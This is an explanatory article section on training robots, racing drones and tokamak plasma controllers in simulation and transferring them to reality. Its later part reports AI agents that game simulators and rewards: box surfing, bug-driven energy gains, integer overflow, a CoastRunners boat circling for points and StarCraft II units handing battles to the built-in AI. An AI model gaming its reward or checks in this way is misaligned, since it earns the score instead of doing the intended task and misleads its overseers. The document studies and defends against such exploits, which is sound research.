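### FetchMan: what reinforcement learning added

FetchMan uses the same library of scenes for a harder task. A humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, has to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using one camera on its head and another on its wrist. Ten times per second, the policy sets a walking speed, a body height and targets for the waist, right arm and gripper. An existing controller moves the legs and keeps the robot balanced. The policy therefore outputs 15 commands instead of 29 joint torques.

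Training began with imitation of successful demonstrations. A scripted controller produced 150,000 of them in about as many different scenes. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations succeeded in 40% of simulated tests. Training on 50,000 raised the success rate to 67%, and training on all 150,000 did not raise it further.

Rayyan and colleagues attribute this ceiling to information that the policy lacks. The scripted controller tracks its phase and switches from walking to reaching at a fixed distance from the bowl. The policy has no memory and sees only the current images. Just before and just after the switch, the images look nearly the same, but the demonstrated actions are completely different. The policy that copied them often reached for the bowl from too far away.

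Reinforcement learning improved on this with the group-relative method that Sim2Reason used for physics questions. The simulator can easily start eight rollouts from exactly the same state, which is practically impossible in a real room. Each rollout earns 1 if the robot lifts the bowl and 0 otherwise. Again, only groups with both successes and failures contribute to training.

One technical obstacle was that the update needs the probability of each action. FetchMan's network generates actions by flow matching, which turns random noise *x* into a movement through a series of small corrections *v*. Calculating the overall probability of a movement is difficult. The solution is to add a little fresh noise at every correction:

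$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_\tau + v\,\Delta\tau,\; \sigma_\tau^2\,\Delta\tau\big)$$

Each correction then follows a normal distribution, whose probability density is easy to compute. The noise also makes the eight rollouts differ from one another.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walk and pick up, imitation only | 67% | 56.7% (17 of 30) |
| Walk and pick up, after reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% (22 of 30) |
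| Pick up only, imitation only | 75% | 72.7% (16 of 22) |
| Pick up only, after reinforcement learning | 79% | 77.2% (17 of 22) |

Most of the gain came in the full task, where the robot has to decide when to stop walking. After reinforcement learning, it walked until the bowl was within reach and only then grasped it. The policy was trained without any real data, and the real trials took place in rooms that were not used in training.

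The improvement in the real world was five extra successes in 30 trials, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the trials alone can't rule out chance. They do agree with the larger simulated test. The gap between simulated and real performance was about 10 points both before and after optimising against the simulator. If the policy had been learning to exploit the simulator's errors, the simulated score would probably have risen more than the real one.

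When Rayyan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the policy that had copied only 5,000 demonstrations, its success rate rose from 40% to 42% at best. They say the gain was small because a weak policy produces too many groups in which all eight rollouts fail. But if the policy had a 40% chance of success in every scene, all eight rollouts would fail in fewer than 2% of groups. The explanation works only if the policy almost always failed in some scenes and almost always succeeded in others. A second policy, which had copied 350,000 demonstrations with many kinds of objects, also began at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62%. The variety of the demonstrations may therefore matter more than the initial success rate, although the second run also used twice as many groups per update.

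Some design choices had much larger effects on the real robot than in simulation. When FetchMan's policy specified absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position, its success rate in simulation fell from 67% to 45%, and it failed all ten real trials of the full task. With MolmoBot's arm, however, absolute positions worked much better in reality and about equally well in simulation, so neither result seems to be a general rule.

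### Mixing simulated and real data

MolmoBot and FetchMan are unusual in using no real robot data. *MolmoB0T* notes that most earlier general-purpose systems used simulated data, if at all, as a small part of a mixture, followed by more training on real data. In mixed training, each batch contains a fixed share α of simulated examples, and the policy minimises

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{real}}$$

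where each *L* is the average error in copying the demonstrated actions. Suppose that an engineer has 50 real demonstrations and 5,000 simulated ones. If the policy sees all of them equally often, only 1% of its training is real. With α = 0.5, it sees each real demonstration 100 times as often as each simulated one. The real examples show how the robot's own cameras and motors behave, and the simulated ones add objects and positions that nobody had time to demonstrate.

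However, a model that can distinguish simulated images from real ones may learn a separate behaviour for each, in which case the variety in simulation doesn't improve the real robot's performance.

Ai2 tried a related approach in the opposite order by training π0.5 further on simulated demonstrations. The model's average success rate in simulation rose from 10% to 36%, compared with 64% for MolmoBot. The low starting point shows that the reality gap also affects policies that go from reality to simulation. Ai2 did not report how the retrained model performed on a real robot.

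### Rebuilding real scenes

Another option is to make the simulation resemble the place where the robot will work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that does this. Engineers record the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. The system reconstructs them as an interactive simulation, then produces thousands of variations in appearance, clutter, physics and camera position. To check the reconstruction, World Labs runs the same sequence of actions in simulation and on the real robot and compares the results.

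This combines system identification with domain randomization. The randomization ranges can be narrower than MolmoBot's because they are centred on one real task, but somebody has to record each new task. The replay test also covers only the replayed actions, and the simulation could be wrong about the other actions a policy will try during training.

In describing its own product, World Labs claims that policies trained this way, without real-world data, learned complex handling tasks and ran for hours on real robots.

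### Where robot skill will come from

The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), expects robots to follow the path of language models, with very large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning, in this case in simulation. Language models that only imitated text were often confidently wrong, and reinforcement learning made them more reliable. Vedder argues that robots trained by imitation are similarly unreliable, and that people can't fix this by correcting the robot on every new task. He is confident that the winning method will be to rebuild real situations in traditional simulators, train there, and return to the real robot.

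Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued for real data in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine agrees that reinforcement learning should follow imitation, but he argues that practice in a simulation of one's own making adds no new information about the world, which has to come from outside. A programmer can supply some by writing equations, but Levine expects that a model trained on real experience will eventually know the details better. In his view, a model has to become very good at using real data before it can make good use of simulation. He contrasts a trainee pilot, who uses a flight simulator to learn to fly real aircraft, with someone who only wants to master a video game. A model trained on both real and simulated data has no built-in reason to treat the simulation as practice for the real world.

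FetchMan supports Vedder on the value of reinforcement learning. Tripling the number of demonstrations did not improve the policy, while practice with a pass/fail reward raised the success rate by 16 points. This doesn't contradict Levine, since the policy was practicing with physics already built into the engine. The run that started from 5,000 demonstrations failed, which also fits Levine's view that a policy needs a good foundation before it can learn from its own experience, although here the foundation was simulated too.

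MolmoBot is harder to reconcile with the claim that real robot data must come first, because it used none and beat models trained on thousands of hours of it. Real data still mattered, though, because both 2026 systems, MolmoBot and FetchMan, read camera images with networks already trained on large collections of ordinary, real pictures. Ai2 kept that part of MolmoBot fixed during training so that it would not adapt to the quirks of simulated images. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced FetchMan's image network with another pretrained one, the simulated success rate fell to 42% and the real robot failed all ten trials of the full task.

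The two sides also draw their evidence from different tasks. MolmoBot and FetchMan mainly move rigid objects, which physics engines simulate fairly well. Physical Intelligence's robots fold laundry and boxes, whose materials are harder to simulate well. Nobody has yet shown comparable results for such materials with simulated data alone. MolmoBot's developers expect simulation to provide data on interactions that are easy to simulate, and real data to be collected for tasks that are hard to simulate or script. They add that a robot may need data from the place where it works, including its own failures there, to be reliable.

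## Racing drones and fusion plasma

A drone in flight does not touch anything, so its simulator can ignore the contacts that make robot hands hard to simulate. At racing speed, however, air flows around the drone in ways that no fast simulator reproduces, and motion blur degrades its camera images. Controllers for fusion plasma have a similar problem, because a simulator fast enough for training has to leave out much of the plasma's physics.

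Engineers have two main remedies for the gap between simulation and reality. They can record real runs and correct the simulator in the states the policy visits, as a Zurich group did with the racing drone Swift. They can also keep the policy out of states that the simulator models poorly, as DeepMind did with a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field.

### Swift's simulator and reward

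*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone-racing system trained to fly three laps of a 75-metre track with seven square gates. Swift estimates its position, velocity and orientation from a camera and an inertial sensor, and corrects the estimate when it detects a gate. The policy, a small neural network, receives this estimate, the positions of the next gate's corners and its own previous action. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a standard flight controller converts into motor commands. The policy never receives images, so the simulator doesn't have to render them.

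The simulator computes each propeller's lift from the square of its speed. Drag and other aerodynamic effects are too complicated to derive from basic physics, so Kaufmann and colleagues modelled them with polynomials fitted to recorded flights. They also modelled the battery and the flight controller, and the simulator predicts the controller's motor commands with less than 1% error.

The reward at each step is

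$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_2\, e^{\lambda_3 \delta_t^4} - c_t - k_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate, and $\delta_t$ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and that gate. Because $\lambda_3$ is negative, the second term rewards the drone for keeping the gate in view, which improves its position estimate. The penalty $c_t$ discourages fast rotation and abrupt commands, and $k_t$ is 5 if the drone crashes, which also ends the rollout, and 0 otherwise.

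The first term adds up to about the same total over a lap at any speed. A faster drone still earns more per rollout, because a rollout lasts at most 1,500 steps and the drone covers more of the track in that time. Training with 100 simulated drones took 50 minutes on one workstation.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

The researchers then flew this first policy on the real track, with motion-capture cameras supplying the drone's exact position. They recorded three runs, about 50 seconds in total, and used them to measure two kinds of error in the simulation.

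One difference between simulation and reality was in the drone's dynamics. The difference between real and simulated acceleration was nearly the same in similar states, so a simple lookup was enough to correct it. For each simulated state and thrust, the program found the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones and added their average difference to the simulated acceleration.

The other was in the position estimates, whose errors varied from run to run even at the same place. Kaufmann and colleagues modelled these errors with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth curves. Each simulated rollout draws one random curve for each of nine quantities (three each for position, velocity and orientation), so the error drifts gradually, as it does in reality. The drift matters because errors that are independent at each step largely cancel out, while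 a drift of 30 centimetres can carry the drone into the edge of a gate.

Swift then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. To check that the recordings still applied to the new policy, the researchers recorded its flights, fitted new corrections and trained again. The simulated lap time changed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of corrections was enough.

The figure of 50 seconds understates the real data that Swift needed, since the aerodynamic polynomials also came from flights on the race track.

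Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives that had no corrections: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller following a precomputed optimal path. All three finished the track in the idealised simulator, and the conventional controller was the fastest. When the test simulator included either realistic aerodynamics or realistic position errors, none of the three completed a lap. Swift finished in every setting.

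These tests ran in simulation, and the position errors came from the same statistical model that Swift had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, so they gave the alternatives access to the model of position errors too. All of them improved, but only Swift finished the track reliably.

### Races against human champions

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, all national or international champions. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Its 15 wins in 25 races are limited evidence that it was better than the human pilots, because a drone exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 15 about one time in five.

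Of Swift's ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. Swift could not perceive the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, while human pilots could slow down when they had a clear lead. Swift responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and it had an inertial sensor, whereas the pilots had to judge motion from video alone. But the pilots' cameras captured four times as many frames per second.

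Swift had not trained to recover from a crash, although human pilots often carry on after one. Its vision system could also fail if the lighting differed from the training data. The corrections applied only to this drone, track and set of sensors, and measuring them required motion capture.

### Racing without motion capture

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 ruled out Swift's method. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed a single camera and an inertial sensor, and prohibited motion capture and precise measurement of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which came from Delft University of Technology.

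The Delft team relied on wide domain randomization instead of fitting corrections, varying nearly all of the simulator's 30 physical parameters by 40% or 50% for most of its policies. The policy sends commands straight to the motors 500 times per second, so the simulator needs no model of a flight controller. Guido de Croon, a member of the team, told Live Science (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*) that training used a stripped-down physics simulator without images.

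The best policy flew two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached 28 metres per second. Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but crash rates did not. Errors in the drone's position estimate caused some of the real crashes. Swift modelled such errors with Gaussian processes, but this simulator left them out.

One policy completed five of seven flights, and both crashes happened because the drone exceeded its accelerometer's 16 g limit. The team changed the drone's position estimator to use the acceleration predicted by a physics model whenever the sensor's reading differed too much from it. Two of four flights had succeeded without this change, and all three flights with it succeeded.

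The team also found a substitute for motion capture. The drone's camera sat on a flexible mount that shifted after crashes and repairs. To recover the camera's angle, a program calculated where the gates should appear in the recorded images and adjusted its estimate of the angle until the calculated positions matched the actual ones. After 40 trial settings, the error was usually less than one degree.

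MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The official results give no finishing time for any of the three in their heats against it, or for MonoRace in the final. MonoRace finished its two earlier heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best time any of the three pilots recorded in the tournament was 19.71 seconds. It was clearly faster, but it won partly because its opponents didn't finish.

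MonoRace also shows that domain randomization can work for racing drones, even though it failed in Swift's comparison. But the two systems differed in many ways, including their position estimators and motor control, so their records don't show which remedy is better. Randomization may also have made MonoRace slower. Its fastest policy used narrower ranges for several parameters than the slower, more reliable ones, although its reward was different too.

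In January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five races to four, according to the organisers' announcement, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (Business Wire, 2026). TII's drone had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, 12.03 seconds, but it hit a gate in the deciding race. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim had been waiting for such a mistake.

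Aisha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, told Khaleej Times for its Arabic report that the drone, unlike Kim, could not recover after a collision. She said unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones could also disrupt it. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues had named crash recovery and lighting as weaknesses of Swift. Turbulence is harder for any simulator to model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that it is chaotic, so tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different flows, and simplified models can't fully capture it.

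### ASAP: correcting a humanoid's commands

Swift's correction changes the simulated acceleration directly. In a humanoid with 23 joints, such a correction must predict many more quantities and can easily overfit. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the commands instead, an idea related to the learned motor model that helped ANYmal walk.

They first trained policies in simulation to imitate human movements from video, such as kicks and jumps. They ran these policies on a real Unitree G1 and recorded its motion. A second network, $\pi^\Delta$, then learned by reinforcement learning to adjust each recorded command so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had. With this network built in, the simulator becomes

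$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator and $a_t$ the policy's command. The original policy trains further in this simulator and then runs on the real robot without the correction.

Suppose a real motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque, while the simulated one delivers all of it. The second network learns to reduce each command by 20%, which makes the simulated motor equally weak. The policy then learns to command 25% more torque. The real robot doesn't need the 20% reduction, because its motor is already weak.

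Gao and colleagues compared several corrections using a second simulator in place of reality. They replayed its recorded commands in the training simulator and measured how far the robot's body strayed from the recorded motion:

| Correction | Error after 0.25 s | Error after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm |
| System identification | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm |
| Learned change to the next state | 24.4 mm | 68.1 mm |
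| Learned change to the command (ASAP) | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm |

ASAP did not reduce the error over a quarter of a second, but more than halved it over a full second. System identification barely helped, because it could adjust only a few kinds of parameter, such as masses and motor gains. The main drawback of correcting commands is that some errors have no equivalent command. For instance, while a robot is in the air, no joint movement can change the path of its centre of mass.

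Correcting all 23 joints would have required recording more than 400 motions on real robots, but the fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke. The researchers instead recorded only 100 motions and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage the simulator represented poorly.

Further training in the corrected simulator reduced the real robot's average position error in a kick from 61 to 50 millimetres. The correction also helped with a movement that was not in the recordings, where the error fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. The team tested only these two movements on the real robot, having chosen them because their reality gap was obvious, and compared ASAP only with the original policy.

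### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss university EPFL. Each policy reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times per second. Conventional control uses several controllers and a program that reconstructs the plasma's shape in real time, and engineers have to redesign much of this for each new shape.

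Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold its heat but makes it unstable. In the study's most elongated plasma, a vertical displacement grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected displacement of 0.1 millimetres would grow by a factor of $e^7$, to about 11 centimetres, in 5 milliseconds.

The simulator, FGE, treats the coils and the vessel as electrical circuits. It assumes that at every moment the magnetic force on the plasma balances its pressure:

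$$J \times B = \nabla p$$

where $J$ is the density of the electric current, $B$ the magnetic field and $\nabla p$ the pressure gradient. FGE does not compute how heat and current spread through the plasma. It describes their distribution with simple polynomials instead. To allow for this, training varied the plasma's resistance, its pressure and how strongly the current concentrates in the centre, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. The researchers also measured the delays and noise of the real sensors and power supplies and added them to the simulation.

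The reward comes from physical targets, such as the plasma's total current and 32 points on its boundary. The program turns the error in each target into a score between 0 and 1 and then combines the scores. For this, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, use the function

$$\text{SmoothMax} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

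where $x_i$ are the scores, $w_i$ their weights and α a negative number. If the shape scores 0.9 and the current 0.3, with equal weights and α = −5, the reward is 0.33, although the average is 0.6. The policy therefore can't make up for a bad current with an excellent shape.

Training took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator. The policies then ran on TCV without further adjustment, taking over from a conventional controller once it had formed the plasma. The shape errors below are root-mean-square distances from the target boundary:

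| Plasma | Shape error |
|---|---|
| Basic sequence: stretch, move and shut down | 0.75 cm |
| Height 1.9 times the width | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake, which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.65 cm |

All of these errors are within the 2 centimetres that Degrave and colleagues considered reasonable. But nobody can measure the boundary directly, and the reconstruction used to calculate them is accurate only to about 1 centimetre, so the differences between the smallest errors mean little.

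Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the test. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only with much more design work.

### Keeping the policy out of bad states

FGE was generally accurate, but the researchers knew it represented some conditions poorly. They penalized the policy for approaching these conditions and stopped the simulation with a large negative reward if it entered them. They call this learned-region avoidance. Similar rules enforced the machine's operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

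The real power supplies could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction and the policy's voltage command was too low. Knowing about this fault let the researchers address it without simulating it in detail. They penalised coil currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage and cross zero quickly.

A short calculation shows why avoidance works. Suppose that the simulator is exact outside some region *B*, and that the policy enters *B* in a share *p* of its simulated rollouts. Until a rollout enters *B*, simulation and reality follow the same probabilities, so the real system enters *B* equally often. Only those rollouts can differ in return. Leaving aside the penalties, if returns lie between 0 and $J_{\max}$, then

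$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big| \;\leq\; p\,J_{\max}$$

If the maximum return is 100, as in a one-second TCV rollout, and *p* = 1%, the performance gap is at most 1 point, however wrong the simulator is inside *B*. A real simulator also has errors outside *B*, which add to the gap.

Degrave and colleagues warn that even with the rules, the policies may cause a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma) on the real machine. They recommend a fallback controller or automatic shutdown for any tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions.

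### Later fusion work

The first policies also left small, constant errors in some quantities. To correct these, Tracey and colleagues gave the policy the current error and its running total. Even a tiny constant error makes the total grow, which prompts the policy to keep adjusting. They also refined the reward to favour precision. These and other changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, and new experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

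The same work cut training time for new tasks to a third or less, partly by splitting long experiments into pieces and starting from policies trained for similar tasks. Solving the simulator's equations less exactly made training two to three times faster without significantly changing the simulated results.

Other groups have since adapted the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a different simulator, NSFsim, and applies the approach to high-performance plasmas in DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) covers control of the plasma's height, and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) covers control of its magnetic configuration.

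*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses learned plasma dynamics to plan how to shut the plasma down safely. This brings fusion closer to Swift's remedy.

### Correct the simulator or restrict the policy?

Both remedies reduce the simulator's average error over the states the policy visits. Swift and ASAP make the simulator more accurate in those states, while the TCV rules change which states the policy visits.

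Correcting the simulator requires recordings of the real system and accurate measurements of its state, which Swift and ASAP both got from motion capture. It also requires a first policy that works well enough to produce useful recordings without wrecking the machine. But nobody has to know in advance what is wrong with the simulator. Swift's lookup corrects an error in acceleration whether it comes from drag, a bent propeller or a weak motor. The lookup has no data, however, on states unlike those in the recordings, such as flight close behind another drone.

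Restricting the policy takes less new data but more expert knowledge. Someone has to know where the equations fail and how the hardware departs from its expected behavior, then write penalties and stopping rules for those problems, which leaves no rule for errors that nobody has noticed. With learned simulators, a penalty on uncertain predictions can replace some of these rules.

The restriction must also allow a good solution. TCV's policies could produce all the required plasma shapes without entering the excluded states. But a racing drone's fastest lap uses nearly all of its thrust and takes it into the conditions that are hardest to simulate, so restricting it to well-modelled flight would mostly slow it down.

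Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's archive of past experiments but doubted that the data were varied enough. There may be no recordings of a new plasma shape. The two-plasma experiment used such a shape, and its policy was trained in a simulator that left out the plasma's pressure.

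## Agents that exploit errors in physics engines

The rules for DeepMind's tokamak policies dealt with simulator errors that the researchers already knew about. Training can also find unknown errors, and an agent can often score very well by exploiting a bug that gives its body energy from nothing or lets it pass through a wall. Most documented cases come from games and simulated creatures that nobody planned to build, but they are still useful because researchers could often trace the behaviour to a specific fault.

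### Hide-and-seek

The best-known case is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used to train two teams of simulated players in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). In the MuJoCo simulation, up to three hiders and three seekers share an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each player is a sphere that can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it.

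During the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. At every later step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Nothing rewards a player for touching a box or a ramp, yet six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Hiders run away and seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them.
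3. After about 100 million, seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building.
5. After about 380 million, seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter.
6. Hiders lock all the boxes as well.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp-locking to be the last new strategy, but the simulated players then learned to ride on top of a box, which the researchers call "box surfing". No person could do this. Someone who stands on a crate and pulls it forward pulls their own body backward just as hard, so the two together don't move. The simulated players, however, moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they weren't touching the ground, so a player that held on to the box beneath it moved the box too. The mistake was in how the simulation modeled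 the players' movement.

An earlier strategy in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game did not need an error in the physics engine. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, the arena at first had no edges. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings describes the behaviour as rare. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step, a hidden player outside the square gets −9 per step, which is worse than the −1 for being seen inside it.

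The researchers left box surfing in the game. The hiders countered it by locking every box, but this worked only partly. Their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

The players also found errors in the contact physics. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall. According to Packt Hub, seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

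### Free energy and missing limits

Many older cases come from artificial evolution, which copies the highest-scoring designs with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats. Like reinforcement learning, it favors solutions that exploit simulator errors. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 surprising results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

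Several stories concern Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who evolved creatures made of blocks in the early 1990s. When he selected them for swimming speed, some shot through the water by twitching small body parts very fast. His simulator used Euler integration, whose errors grow with the speed of the motion. Take a part that swings back and forth at angular frequency ω, as if on a spring. Its energy *E* should stay constant, but each Euler step of length Δ*t* changes it to

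$$E_{\text{new}} = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)\,E$$

With 10-millisecond time steps, the energy of a part that swings once per second grows by 48% every second, and the energy of one that swings five times per second grows by a factor of about 12,000. Sims later used a more accurate method that shortens the time step when the estimated error is too large.

Physics engines can also add energy by mistake when bodies overlap. Some of Sims's jumping creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code that threw the creatures into the air. Nick Cheney and colleagues later found a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few. The robots' lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the engine pushed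 the cells out, which made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor.

A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 10 millimetres into the ground in a 10-millisecond step. If the engine then pushes the cell out like a spring, the energy the cell gains grows with the square of the depth, so doubling the time step can quadruple the gain. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

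Other simulators leave out a physical limit. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. These controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the computer sometimes recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score for low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Simulated robots that slide along walls similarly benefit from missing friction.

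William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that let atoms occupy the same place. The search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Their model had passed earlier checks, presumably because nobody had tested it on such arrangements.

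### Wrong physics or the wrong reward?

Some of the odd behaviour in Sims's experiments came from a loose success condition rather than errors in the physics. When he rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, some evolved into tall towers that fell over. Real towers fall over too, so better physics would not have prevented this. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

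An engineer can tell a simulator exploit from a badly specified reward by asking what the behaviour would earn in reality under the same reward. A twitching swimmer is a simulator exploit because its return is high in simulation ($J_{\text{sim}}$) but low in reality ($J_{\text{real}}$). A falling tower is the result of a badly specified reward because its return is high in both, even though its designer doesn't want that behaviour.

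The score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners is a clear example of a bad reward. OpenAI researchers trained a policy to maximize the score, expecting it to win races. Dharna and colleagues recount that the policy instead circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the course. The policy was trained in the same game it was meant to play, so there was no gap between simulation and reality to exploit.

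Running away forever is harder to classify because it breaks no law of physics. On an endless plain, a person with a head start and a portable wall could do the same. The missing fence is a simulator error if the game is supposed to represent a fenced playground, but if it represents open country, the physics is fine and the rules need a boundary.

Dharna and colleagues count it as a weakness of the environment because the researchers changed both the environment and the reward to stop it. They discuss a similar case in the strategy game StarCraft II, where policies moved their units out of the area they controlled so that the game's competent built-in AI took over and won their battles. The developers changed what happened at the boundary. If they had introduced a penalty instead, Dharna and colleagues would have called the behaviour a reward problem.

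Classifying a behaviour by how it is repaired is unsatisfying, because the category then depends on which repair the programmer chooses. Asking what return the behaviour would earn in the real system gives a more stable answer, but someone must first specify that system. Even box surfing is not clearly an exploit if the spheres represent drones, whose propellers can push against the air.

### Defences and what they miss

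The can that PhysX threw out of a basket makes a good test of several defences. Zhou and colleagues placed it in the basket at 300 positions near the recorded one, with no robot present, and compared engines and settings:

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown out | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
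| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, faster contact correction | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Extra solver iterations are meant to make contact forces more accurate, but they nearly doubled the exit speed. Shorter time steps could also raise it, because PhysX would have less time to remove a false overlap in a single step. Removing a typical overlap of 21.5 millimetres in one step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second with 4-millisecond steps, and would require 10.8 with 2-millisecond steps.

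Smaller time steps reduce integration errors. For the part that swings five times per second, halving the step cuts the growth in energy from about 12,000-fold to about 130-fold per second. But a twitch about 40% faster cancels the improvement, so the search may find faster twitches.

Limiting how fast the engine separates bodies worked well for the can, but it may interfere with ordinary contacts. When Zhou and colleagues applied a limit of 1 metre per second throughout new rollouts, one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, although only 2 of the 20 original rollouts had contained a false ejection.

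A less intrusive option is to check the energy instead of limiting it. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) test recorded motion against relations that must hold, such as constant energy in a frictionless pendulum or a fixed distance between two joints. Without sensor noise, the method located all 15 planted faults. In the seven cases with a single wrong parameter, it also identified the parameter.

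A simulator can pass every such check and still be wrong. An energy check would probably miss box surfing, because the work done by the player's force accounts for all the energy. A momentum check would detect box surfing if the check required every change in momentum to come from contact with another body.

Running the same behaviour in a second engine exposes faults specific to the first. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. But MuJoCo's share rose to 42% with faster contact correction, so a disagreement between engines may come from their settings. A disagreement also doesn't show which engine is right, and the comparison can miss errors caused by simplifications both engines share, such as perfectly rigid bodies. Box surfing would still work in any engine if the programmer kept the rule that players move by applying force to themselves.

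### Making an exploit unreliable

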